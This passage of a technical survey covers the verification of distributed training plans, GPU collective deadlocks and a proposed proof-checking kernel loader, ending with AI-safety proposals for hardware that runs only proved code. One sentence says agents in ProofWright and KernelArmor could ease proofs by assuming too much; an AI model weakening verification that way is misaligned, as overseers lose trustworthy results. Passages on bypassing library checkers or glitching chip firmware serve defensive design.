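With more dimensions, the solver checks every cell whose indices are all 0 or 1. Sums over a whole tensor need a separate argument by induction. If two ways of combining numbers give the same result for two numbers, and the order of the numbers doesn't matter, then both ways give the same result for any longer list.

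The proof would not cover a plan that treats cell 1,000 differently from cell 1, since a check on small tensors would never reach that cell. Table lookups and operations that select the largest values also lack the required regular form, so Lu and colleagues handle them separately. They wrote the shrinking rules and the symbolic versions of the operations by hand, about 500 lines for 40 operations. A consumer has to trust these definitions, because a wrong shrinking rule could hide a real difference.

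### Plans for thousands of GPUs

Lu and colleagues verified plans for six models on a machine with 32 processor cores and 1.34 terabytes of memory. The number of GPUs refers to how many each plan is meant to run on, since the check doesn't run the plan.

| Model | GPUs in the plan | Verification time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 512 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 512 | 2.4 |
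| Llama 3, 405 billion | 8,192 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 design, 16 billion | 128 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 design, 236 billion | 512 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 2,048 | 9.0 |

Making the tensors larger barely affects these times, but adding layers or GPUs increases them. Nine hours is short compared with the training. In a talk on the work, Lu and colleagues estimated that training Llama 3 took about three months and cost about $100 million.

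The team also reproduced 14 real bugs in small plans for the 8-billion-parameter model, and TrainVerify detected each one within a minute. It found new bugs in nnScaler, the framework that generates the plans. One bug let nnScaler divide a text among several GPUs without dividing the table that marks each word's position, so each GPU numbered its part as if it were the beginning of the text.

The theorem covers less than the term "training plan" suggests. nnScaler generates both the plan and the one-GPU version, so TrainVerify would miss an error that changes both in the same way. The code that computes the overall size of the gradients lies outside nnScaler's graph, so the proof uses an equivalent operation added to the graph by hand. The proof also reduces the weight update to a simple local operation. Some plans deliberately approximate the original model to reduce communication. The user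 can tell TrainVerify to substitute the exact computation in these plans, but the proof then covers a different plan from the one the GPUs run.

### Faster checkers that compare fewer cases

In *It Takes Two to Entangle*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe Entangle, a checker they built after several such bugs had appeared at ByteDance. Entangle checks whether rearranging, joining or adding the distributed program's outputs is enough to reconstruct the one-GPU model's outputs. If so, the distributed program *refines* the model, even if the two programs' outputs aren't equal.

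Suppose the model computes F = AB − E on two GPUs, with A and B divided as in the earlier example of a shared multiplication. The GPUs compute C₁ = A₁B₁ and C₂ = A₂B₂. They then perform a *reduce-scatter*, which adds the two matrices and gives each GPU one half of the sum, D₁ or D₂. Each GPU subtracts its half of E. Entangle goes through the model's operations in order and applies algebraic rules to express each result in terms of the distributed tensors:

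```
AB = C1 + C2
AB = D1 joined to D2
F  = F1 joined to F2
```

The last line is the *output relation*, which describes how to recover the model's output. If Entangle can't find such a relation, it reports the operation where it failed, which helps a programmer find the bug.

One ByteDance bug shows why checking tensor shapes isn't enough. The program split the inputs X by rows and the weights A by columns, and its GPUs computed only X₁A₁ and X₂A₂. The full product also needs X₁A₂ and X₂A₁, so joining or adding the GPUs' results couldn't produce it, even though every tensor had the expected size.

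However, refinement alone would accept the program with the missing all-reduce from the first example, because 11 is the sum of the outputs 3 and 8. The user has to read the output relation or state the required one in advance, for instance that each GPU must hold the full answer. Three of the nine real bugs in the Entangle evaluation violated such an expectation. TrainVerify avoids this problem by taking the required relation from the lineage.

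Entangle took at most 245 seconds per check, but its test cases were much smaller than TrainVerify's, with at most eight layers and eight-way parallelism. For most models it checked only the forward pass. Wang, Ding and colleagues did not test data or pipeline parallelism, because the PyTorch tool that records the graphs could not capture them properly. Entangle can also reject a correct program if several operations are merged in only one of the two versions.

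*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, which checked a 405-billion-parameter Llama model in 2 minutes and 37 seconds on an ordinary six-core processor. Scalify tracks a few facts about each tensor. If two GPUs each hold part of a row and the matching part of a column, their products are *partial* results. An all-reduce turns partial results into full copies. If a program uses a partial result as a full one, no rule applies and Scalify reports the operation. It recognizes identical layers and analyzes them only once.

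The paper contrasts this speed with "days" for TrainVerify, although Lu and colleagues report 8 hours for their 405-billion-parameter plan. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Scalify checked inference, which has no gradients, across 32 cores of Amazon's AI chips, while TrainVerify checked a training step across 8,192 GPUs. Scalify found five previously unknown bugs in Amazon's software and 17 of 19 known ones.

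It also catches errors in the order of the data. In one Amazon bug, the software stored the words of two texts a and b as a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂. To separate the texts, it cut the list in half. This gave [a₁, b₁] and [a₂, b₂], which have the same shape as the correct result, [a₁, a₂] and [b₁, b₂].

*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents Emerge, a tool that compares separately written versions of the same model, such as those in Hugging Face's Transformers and vLLM. Emerge runs both versions, looks for intermediate tensors with matching values, and proposes rules to explain the matches. A solver proves some of these rules, but when a rule involves kernels whose meaning Emerge can't analyse, the tool only tests the rule on random inputs. A result of "equivalent" may therefore rest partly on tests. Developers confirmed eight new problems that Emerge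 found.

Rule-based tools are weaker as certificates because the consumer has to trust their rules. Entangle has about 4,100 lines of code for stating its rules and checking properties such as shapes, but it does not prove the rules. One false rule could let a faulty plan pass, much as a false axiom did in Special J.

### From the plan to the running program

Lu and colleagues' proof covers the plan but not the software that carries it out. They assume that the kernels, the communication library and the management of memory buffers are correct. A program with a correct plan could therefore still update the buffers for only some of the weights, a type of bug they list as out of scope. Ma, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems*, found that 45.1% of the types of bug symptom were unique to distributed frameworks. The most common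 were failures during setup, memory problems and poor performance, and a proof that two graphs compute the same function would rule out few of these.

The program can also hang. A *collective* operation, such as an all-reduce, normally finishes only when every GPU in its group has joined. If GPU 0 starts collective A and waits for it before starting B, while GPU 1 starts B and waits for it before starting A, both wait forever. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Code stuck at cuda.synchrize()* suggests this as a possible cause of a user's frozen training job.

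*Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) describes a training job on 16 GPUs that hung after about five hours, seven steps from the end of a pass through the data. The GPUs had different numbers of data blocks, so one entered the all-reduce that comes before saving a checkpoint while the other fifteen were still training and waiting in a reduce-scatter. A watchdog program reported the hang after three hours, during which the monitoring tools still showed the GPUs as busy. The fix was to make every GPU stop after the same number of steps. Checking the plan for a single step would not have found this bug, because it was in the loop that repeats the step.

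### Proving that collectives cannot deadlock

Comparing the GPUs two at a time is not enough to rule out deadlock. In this example, GPUs 0 and 1 share collective A, GPUs 1 and 2 share B, and GPUs 2 and 0 share C:

```
GPU 0:  A, then C
GPU 1:  B, then A
GPU 2:  C, then B
```

GPU 0 waits for GPU 1, GPU 1 waits for GPU 2, and GPU 2 waits for GPU 0. They deadlock even though each pair of GPUs has at most one collective in common, so no pair can run its shared collectives in conflicting orders.

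A single order for all the collectives in the program prevents deadlock if each GPU starts its own collectives in that order. The proof assumes that each collective finishes once all its members have joined, and that every GPU's own computation between collectives ends. Suppose some collectives never finish, and consider the first of these in the order. Every earlier collective has finished, so all the members of this one reach it and join. It then finishes, which is a contradiction.

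Research on message-passing programs offers ways to establish such an order. MPI, the standard interface for programs on supercomputers, requires all members of a group to call its collectives in the same order, but an ordinary compiler doesn't check this. With *session types*, a programmer writes one protocol for the whole system, and a tool derives from it the sequence of messages that each process must send and receive. A type checker then confirms that each process follows its sequence. In the standard theory, processes that pass this check cannot deadlock within a single session. For a training program, the protocol could list the collectives in each step, and the types could serve as a small certificate. However, ordinary PyTorch code has no such types, and the theory would have to cover programs whose collectives depend on the data.

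Branches and loops are the difficult part, because all GPUs have to make the same choice. *Online Dynamic Batching with Formal Guarantees for LLM Training* (2026) proves that they do in a program that groups training examples as it runs. At the start of each round, every GPU joins an *all-gather*, an exchange that gives each GPU the data from all the others. Every GPU then applies the same rule to this shared data to decide whether to perform a second exchange and whether to stop, so they all make the same decisions. By induction, they enter every round together and leave the loop together. A training loop that decided when to stop in this way would have avoided the failure with the 16 GPUs.

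For pipeline parallelism, *A Readiness-Driven Runtime for Pipeline-Parallel Training under Runtime Variability* (2026) proves that a scheduler that runs whichever task is ready can't deadlock, assuming reliable computation and communication. The proof is a written argument about the algorithm and doesn't cover the code that implements it.

The communication library can also invalidate the proof. A collective runs as a kernel and occupies part of the GPU while it waits, so two collectives that start at the same time can block each other even if the program orders them consistently. In *Comprehensive Deadlock Prevention for GPU Collective Communication*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe GPU collectives as inherently susceptible to deadlock and try to prevent it. In *dl²*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) aim to detect deadlocks instead. A detector can save hours of computing time, but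 it doesn't give a consumer a guarantee before the program starts.

### Failures and restarts

Hardware failures undermine the argument about a single order, because a failed GPU never joins its next collective. *Mycroft* (2025), which presents a tool for tracing such problems, lists crashes, silent timeouts and slowdowns among those that can occur in a large run. After a failure, the program has to detect it, stop the other GPUs and restart from a checkpoint.

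A proof that a restart is correct would have to show that all parts of the checkpoint come from the same step. If GPU 0 saved its weights after step 100 and GPU 1 saved its weights after step 99, the restored model is one that training never produced. The checkpoint also has to include the optimizer's state, as well as the position in the training data, because the restarted run may otherwise skip or repeat examples. TrainVerify, Entangle and Scalify analyse computation graphs, so they don't address any of this.

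A restart may also use fewer GPUs, which requires a new plan and therefore a new check. Summing gradients in the recommendation models caused damage when training resumed on a different number of GPUs.

### Memory that several GPUs or kernels use at once

The memory models are also incomplete. Koska and colleagues can join the proofs of two kernels only if both are on the same *stream*, a queue whose kernels run one after another. NVIDIA's driver clears old data from the first-level caches between these kernels. Their model doesn't cover kernels that run at the same time, CPU writes to GPU memory while a kernel is running, or memory shared by several GPUs.

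To save time, training programs often start the all-reduce for one layer's gradients while the GPU is still computing the next layer's. If a later kernel reuses the first layer's buffer too early, it can overwrite gradients that the all-reduce is still reading. When two kernels run at once, neither leaves a single finished state for the other to start from. In its tests, KernelArmor missed the known races that involved another launch, the CPU or a second GPU.

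When one GPU writes directly into a second GPU's memory, a flag with GPU scope gives the second GPU no guarantees, so both need to use system scope. Data sent between machines also travels through network hardware. Koska and colleagues point out that a model of these transfers would have to include the network's rules for when a transfer is complete and how completion relates to what a GPU's threads can see.

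### A certificate for one training step

In principle, proofs about kernels and proofs about plans fit together well. For the two-GPU multiplication, the argument would have four parts:

```
kernel on GPU 0:   p0 = x0*w0
kernel on GPU 1:   p1 = x1*w1
all-reduce:        both GPUs then hold p0 + p1
plan:              p0 + p1 is the model's output
```

LARK or a similar system could supply the kernel theorems, and TrainVerify checks the plan. Both treat numbers as exact reals, so their definitions of matrix multiplication could agree. The all-reduce needs a separate theorem about the communication library, and so far the plan checkers assume that theorem without proof.

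Joining these parts requires facts that none of the four theorems contains. The certificate must show that the host code passes the right addresses, sizes and layouts, so that the result of one kernel meets the precondition of the next. KernelArmor already derives some of its preconditions from the host code. The certificate must also show that each kernel changes only its output. A LARK theorem would still hold if the kernel on GPU 0 computed p₀ correctly but overwrote w₀, which the backward pass needs. A proof of memory safety would rule this out if it allowed the kernel to write only to its output. Finally, the certificate must show that each kernel finishes before an exchange reads its result, and that all GPUs start their collectives in a consistent order.

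Extending the proof from one step to a whole run requires a loop invariant. With data parallelism, a natural choice is that every copy of the model starts each step with the weights the one-GPU model would have. If every GPU receives the same correct average gradient and applies the same update, the invariant still holds at the next step. A restart from a checkpoint must restore the invariant. This argument is exact over the real numbers, but it doesn't cover rounding errors, which can build up over many thousands of steps.

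There would be far fewer kernel proofs than kernel launches. The 405-billion-parameter Llama model has 126 layers of mostly the same design, so one proof for each distinct kernel and set of sizes could serve many layers and GPUs. For each launch, the certificate would then only have to show that the kernel's precondition holds. The proof about the plan grows with the number of GPUs, but Scalify's treatment of repeated layers suggests that much of this work can be reused too.

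The plan checkers would also have to produce evidence that a small checker can verify. TrainVerify returns a solver's verdict, so a consumer who doubts it has to repeat a run of up to nine hours. Entangle comes closer because it outputs a relation, which Wang and colleagues describe as a certificate. The relation doesn't show why it is true, but Entangle could also record which rule it applied at each step. A checker could then repeat those steps without searching, provided someone had first proved the rules.

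Nobody has yet assembled such a certificate. The closest multi-kernel example is Koska and colleagues' proof of a small mixture-of-experts layer, which covers three kernel launches in sequence on one GPU. It doesn't cover a backward pass, communication between GPUs or a weight update.

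## Building a proof-checking loader for accelerators

A certificate protects a machine only if software on that machine blocks kernels that lack one. Nobody has yet built a loader that does this for GPU kernels, but the systems described so far contain most of the parts it would need.

### From a package to an approved kernel

The producer sends a package that contains the kernel, a certificate and the preconditions of its theorem. The loader then works as follows:

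1. It makes its own copy of the kernel and computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact bytes. The producer can't swap the kernel after this step.
2. It translates the bytes into the form that the proof refers to and confirms the translation by printing it back as text, as LARK does.
3. It computes the required statement from the consumer's policy, the consumer's machine model and the stated preconditions. It ignores any copy of the policy or the model in the package, because the producer could have altered it.
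4. It confirms that the proof establishes exactly this statement and uses only axioms that the consumer permits. Because a Lean file can run programs, this step belongs in an isolated process. The loader also sets limits on time and memory before it reads the certificate, as Cai and colleagues do in Keel.
5. It stores the hash and the preconditions, along with the versions of the policy, the model and the checker.
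6. At each launch, it looks up the kernel's hash and tests the preconditions on the actual arguments.

If someone found a false rule, as League did in Special J, the consumer could use the version numbers to find and delete every approval that depended on it, then check those kernels again.

The test at launch also removes a weakness of ProofWright and KernelArmor, whose agents could make a proof easier by assuming too much. Here an excessive assumption harms only the producer, because it restricts when the kernel can run. If the precondition requires arrays of 1,024 cells, the loader refuses to launch the kernel on arrays of 1,000, and if the precondition contradicts itself, the loader never launches the kernel at all.

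### Facts that only the launch supplies

Necula and Lee's packet filters didn't need this test because the operating-system kernel set the registers that the precondition described. On a GPU, the host code chooses the addresses, sizes and number of threads for each launch, and it often comes from the same untrusted source as the GPU kernel.

In the kernel that doubles 1,000 four-byte numbers, thread t of block b handles index i = 256b + t and, if i < 1000, reads x[i] and writes y[i].

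| Rule | Proof at load time | Test at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bounds | Every access has 0 ≤ i < 1000 | At least 4,000 bytes at x that the program may read, and 4,000 at y that it may write |
| Alignment | Every address is x or y plus a multiple of 4 | x and y are multiples of 4 |
| Overflow | i fits into 32 bits if b < 8,388,608 | The grid has at most 8,388,608 blocks |
| Races | Threads with t < 256 all have different values of i | Grid and blocks have one dimension, with at most 256 threads per block |
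| Overlap | No thread reads what another writes if the arrays are separate | x + 4000 ≤ y or y + 4000 ≤ x |

The limit on threads per block is easy to overlook, but with 512 threads per block, thread 256 of block 0 and thread 0 of block 1 would both write y[256]. A launch with only three blocks of 256 threads is safe but leaves the last 232 results unwritten, so a policy that includes functional equivalence would also require at least four full blocks.

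These checks take about a dozen comparisons and a search in the list of allocated memory. They have to be fast because a kernel may finish in microseconds. On an H100, Zhang and colleagues' verified PTX kernels took between 2 and 11 microseconds each. When a program repeats a fixed sequence of launches with the same arguments, the loader could check the whole sequence once, as long as the memory stays allocated.

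The tests are trusted code and can contain the same mistakes as kernels. Suppose the length is a parameter n, and the loader computes the required 4n bytes in 32-bit arithmetic. For n = 1,073,741,824, the result wraps around to 0, and an array of any size passes the test.

Some preconditions, such as an array being sorted or containing no NaNs, take too long to test this way because the loader would have to read the entire input. Another kernel might also change the input after the test. It is better to rely on the previous kernel's proof, if the postcondition it establishes guarantees what the next kernel needs.

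The facts must also stay true while the kernel runs. A launch call normally returns before the GPU has finished, so the host code could free x or start copying into it while the kernel is still using it. The loader must keep the memory allocated and prevent other work from writing to it until the kernel ends. This reduces the overlap between copying and computing that speeds up training.

### Obstacles in today's GPU software

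If a package contains PTX, NVIDIA's driver translates it into machine code after the loader has checked it, so a driver update can change the code that runs without changing the PTX or its certificate. To prevent this, the loader could run a fixed version of NVIDIA's translator itself, store the hash of the output and give only that machine code to the driver. The consumer still has to trust the translator, but its version can no longer change unnoticed.

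PyTorch's compiler causes a different problem because it generates kernels while the program runs. If checking each of the five candidates it times took two minutes, the user would wait ten minutes before the first matrix multiplication. A producer can avoid the wait by running the compiler in advance for the expected array sizes and shipping the fastest kernels with certificates. For other sizes, the loader could fall back on a slower approved kernel. A compiler might also deliver the proof with the code, as de Castelnau's OptiGPU does for simple kernels.

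Closed libraries are harder to replace. NVIDIA's cuBLAS comes without source code or certificates, and its fast routines use instructions that LARK rejects. For one batch of matrix multiplications, cuBLAS was 2.3 times as fast as the verified CUDA kernel. Few users would accept a loader that banned it. The loader could instead approve the library by checking its hash and NVIDIA's signature, then test the buffers at each call, much as KernelArmor checks them in its proofs. The guarantee would then cover programs' calls to cuBLAS but not the library's own behavior.

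Finally, checking a LARK certificate requires a full Lean installation, which is far too much software for a driver. A separate server could check the certificate once and sign the kernel's hash, so each machine would only have to verify that signature. The machines would then depend on that server, but a large consumer can run its own.

A small checker might be enough for memory safety alone. The conditions in the table above concern fixed-width integers, as Keel's certificates do, and Keel is small enough to run inside Linux. Someone would still have to write a condition generator for PTX, and that generator would become part of the trusted computing base. The producer would also have to supply the loop invariants.

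### Seconds and minutes instead of milliseconds

Necula and Lee's checker needed 1 to 3 milliseconds for a packet filter in 1996. The known times for GPU kernels are much longer. SentryWard's median is about 15 seconds, and a KernelArmor check takes roughly 100 to 140 seconds. These are times for repeating an automatic analysis, not for checking a finished proof. Zhang and colleagues don't report how long it takes to rebuild a LARK certificate. The steps of a LARK run that involve no AI model, which include assembling the certificate, typically took 36 to 157 seconds and at most 352, so a rebuild probably takes minutes.

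A 100-second check of a GPU kernel takes about 50,000 times as long as the 2-millisecond check of a packet filter in 1996, even though today's computers are far faster. A packet filter is a much simpler program, though. A two-minute delay before the first launch hardly matters for a kernel that will run for months, but it rules the method out for a compiler that produces new kernels every few seconds.

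### gpu_ext: a load-time check that runs on GPUs

The nearest working system is *gpu_ext* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which checks small add-on eBPF programs, called policies, before they run in the GPU driver or inside GPU kernels. A policy might choose which data to move into GPU memory before a kernel needs it. For a 59-gigabyte language model on a GPU with 32 gigabytes of memory, such a policy made text generation 4.8 times as fast as the application's own method of keeping part of the model on the CPU.

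The check has two stages. First, Linux's eBPF verifier examines the policy as it would any other eBPF program, including its memory accesses and loops. But that verifier assumes a single thread, while the 32 threads of a warp reach a policy together. A second pass therefore works out which values are the same for the whole warp. Only those values may decide a branch, set the length of a loop or select the table entry that a policy updates. In simplified form:

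```
if region == 5: ...        same region for the whole warp:  accepted
if address > limit: ...    a different address per thread:  rejected
```

A policy can still use the addresses if it first combines them into one value for the warp. One thread then runs the policy and passes the decision to the others. The second pass also forbids barriers across the whole GPU and limits how many instructions, helper calls and memory operations a policy may use.

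Programs ran less than 0.2% slower with the driver's hooks switched on but no policy attached. Three monitoring tools that run partly or wholly on the GPU slowed a language model's prompt processing by 3 to 14%. Comparable tools built with NVBit, which inserts code into GPU programs without checking that it is safe, slowed it by 85 to 93%. These figures measure the overhead of running the hooks and policies, since the check happens only once.

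gpu_ext doesn't use certificates, and its goal is more modest than that of proof-carrying code. It trusts the administrator who loads the policies and guards against their mistakes, not against an attack. It also trusts the compiler that turns policies into PTX, the driver and the GPU's firmware. Above all, it checks only the policy. The kernel to which it attaches the policy can still write outside its arrays.

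An approved policy can still perform poorly. In one experiment, a policy that always moved waiting work to idle parts of the GPU increased latency by 20% because the work was very uneven. The interface limits the harm a bad decision can do. For example, a policy can reorder the list of memory regions the driver will evict, but it can't remove a region from it.

eunomia-dev's *A Taxonomy of GPU Bugs* sorts GPU defects into 19 classes and concludes that a verifier can handle all but three by examining the policy alone. Two of the three are hidden assumptions about the block size and other launch settings. For these, a policy would declare its requirements, and the software would test them when attaching the policy to a kernel, much like the launch tests for the doubling kernel. The taxonomy leaves the third class, races between the CPU and the GPU, to tools that monitor the running program.

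This favourable result depends on restricting policies to their own data, because a policy that can't write to a kernel's arrays can't cause a race there. An ordinary kernel has to write to those arrays, so a loader for kernels can't ban the writes as gpu_ext does, and needs a proof that they don't cause races.

The two kinds of loader would also interfere with each other. gpu_ext takes a kernel's PTX shortly before launch, inserts jumps to the policy and loads the altered version. A proof-checking loader would compute a different hash for that version and refuse to run it. To accept it, the loader would need a proof about the combined program, or a general theorem that the inserted code leaves the kernel's registers and data unchanged.

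### Where to put the checker

Where to put the checker depends on whom the loader has to stop. A cluster owner who wants protection from strangers' code can put the checker in the operating system, which the owner controls. A government that wants to restrict the owner can't rely on the operating system, because the owner can replace it.

The simplest place to put the proof checker is a library such as Hugging Face's kernel loader. A checker there would catch honest mistakes, but a hostile Python program could bypass it and call the GPU software directly.

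The driver is harder to avoid, but Zheng and colleagues explain that ordinary programs can send commands to the GPU through a shared area of memory without calling the driver each time. A driver could therefore check a kernel when a program loads it and still miss the launches. To test every precondition, it would have to take over the command queue, which would slow each launch.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares places that a chip's owner can't easily change, including the GPU's firmware. NVIDIA's chips reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors, some of which form a control unit with access to the whole GPU, including its memory controllers. A chip with *secure boot* runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so only the manufacturer could add a checker, and outsiders would find it hard to audit. An attacker with physical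 access might also get the chip to accept other firmware by disturbing its voltage during the signature check.

The other option is a separate *guarantee processor* inside an enclosure that reveals tampering or disables the chip in response. Such a processor can be small and have a public design, so rival governments could each inspect it. Three such processors from different manufacturers could check each other's results and vote. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the processor into new accelerators would take 1 to 4 years, and that replacing older accelerators in frontier AI development would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Even if manufacturers had begun when the estimate appeared in April 2025, they would not finish the replacement before the end of 2028.

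Adding the processor to existing machines, for instance by replacing the network card, would be quicker. From there it could inspect and block data moving between servers, but it could not detect a kernel launch inside one server. Requiring a proof for every kernel means controlling the path by which code reaches the GPU. Petrie and Aarne also point out that monitoring the instructions sent to an accelerator helps only if one trusts the accelerator to execute them.

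Neither place would suit a full Lean installation, so the hardware would only verify a server's signature and test the launch.

### Chips that run only proved programs

Some AI-safety researchers want to make such a loader compulsory. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose GPUs that run only proof-carrying code that meets the chip's specification. AI systems could write the code and the proofs, but not the proof checker, and people would keep control of the specification. The GPU would be one of several barriers. For example, to stop terrorists from using AI to make and spread a virus, DNA synthesizers and drones would also require proofs before operating.

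To show that proofs are easy to check, Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the proof system Metamath that has only 300 lines of Python. It is a fair example of a small checker, but a GPU loader also needs a model of the machine and a policy, and both are much harder to get right than the checker.

They also expect that the powerful programs people deploy will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy inside to verify. AI tools would turn what a network has learned into ordinary code and prove that code safe. Without this conversion, a loader can do little to control how people use a model, because harmless and dangerous models share the same kernels, which take the weights as input.

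*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for proofs about effects outside the computer. Its framework combines a safety specification with a *world model*, a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. One of its examples is a data centre that must keep its customers' programs apart, obey legal limits on computing power and block unauthorized applications.

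*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces hardware-enabled guarantees, which are meant to let AI developers show that they have kept to agreed rules without revealing their models. The guarantees don't require a formal proof for each program. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a developer could state why a job complies, so the hardware would only have to verify that claim. This resembles proof-carrying code, although the evidence could also be a log or a measurement of power use.

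The main objection to all these plans is that "harmless", unlike memory safety, has no precise definition. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed model of the world, and people would still disagree about some cases of harm. A measurable substitute may work until someone optimizes for it. For example, a limit on the size of a training run gives developers a reason to get the same abilities from a smaller run.

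They respond by proposing to start with narrower specifications. They suggest AI hardware that works only in certain places or until a certain date, or that an authority can slow down or switch off remotely. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise recommend starting with well-defined problems, such as keeping anyone without valid credentials out of a computer.

The reply is sound, but many of these policies don't need proof-carrying code. Whether a chip is in the right country or its licence has expired doesn't depend on which kernel it is about to run, so enforcing these policies requires secure hardware but no proof about the kernel.

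Proofs help when the policy concerns what the program will do. If a policy limits the number of arithmetic operations, for example, a certificate could establish that a kernel for multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix uses at most 2·M·N·K of them, or about 137 billion for 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Before each launch, the loader would add this bound to a running total and refuse the launch if the total would exceed the limit. A user could still divide the job among several chips, so the chips would have to combine their totals securely.

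The strongest case for a first loader is a cluster that several customers share. The loader must prevent one customer's kernel from reading or changing another's data, and a memory policy can express that requirement directly. The cluster's owner is also the consumer who checks the proofs, so the checker can run in the owner's software and doesn't require new chips.
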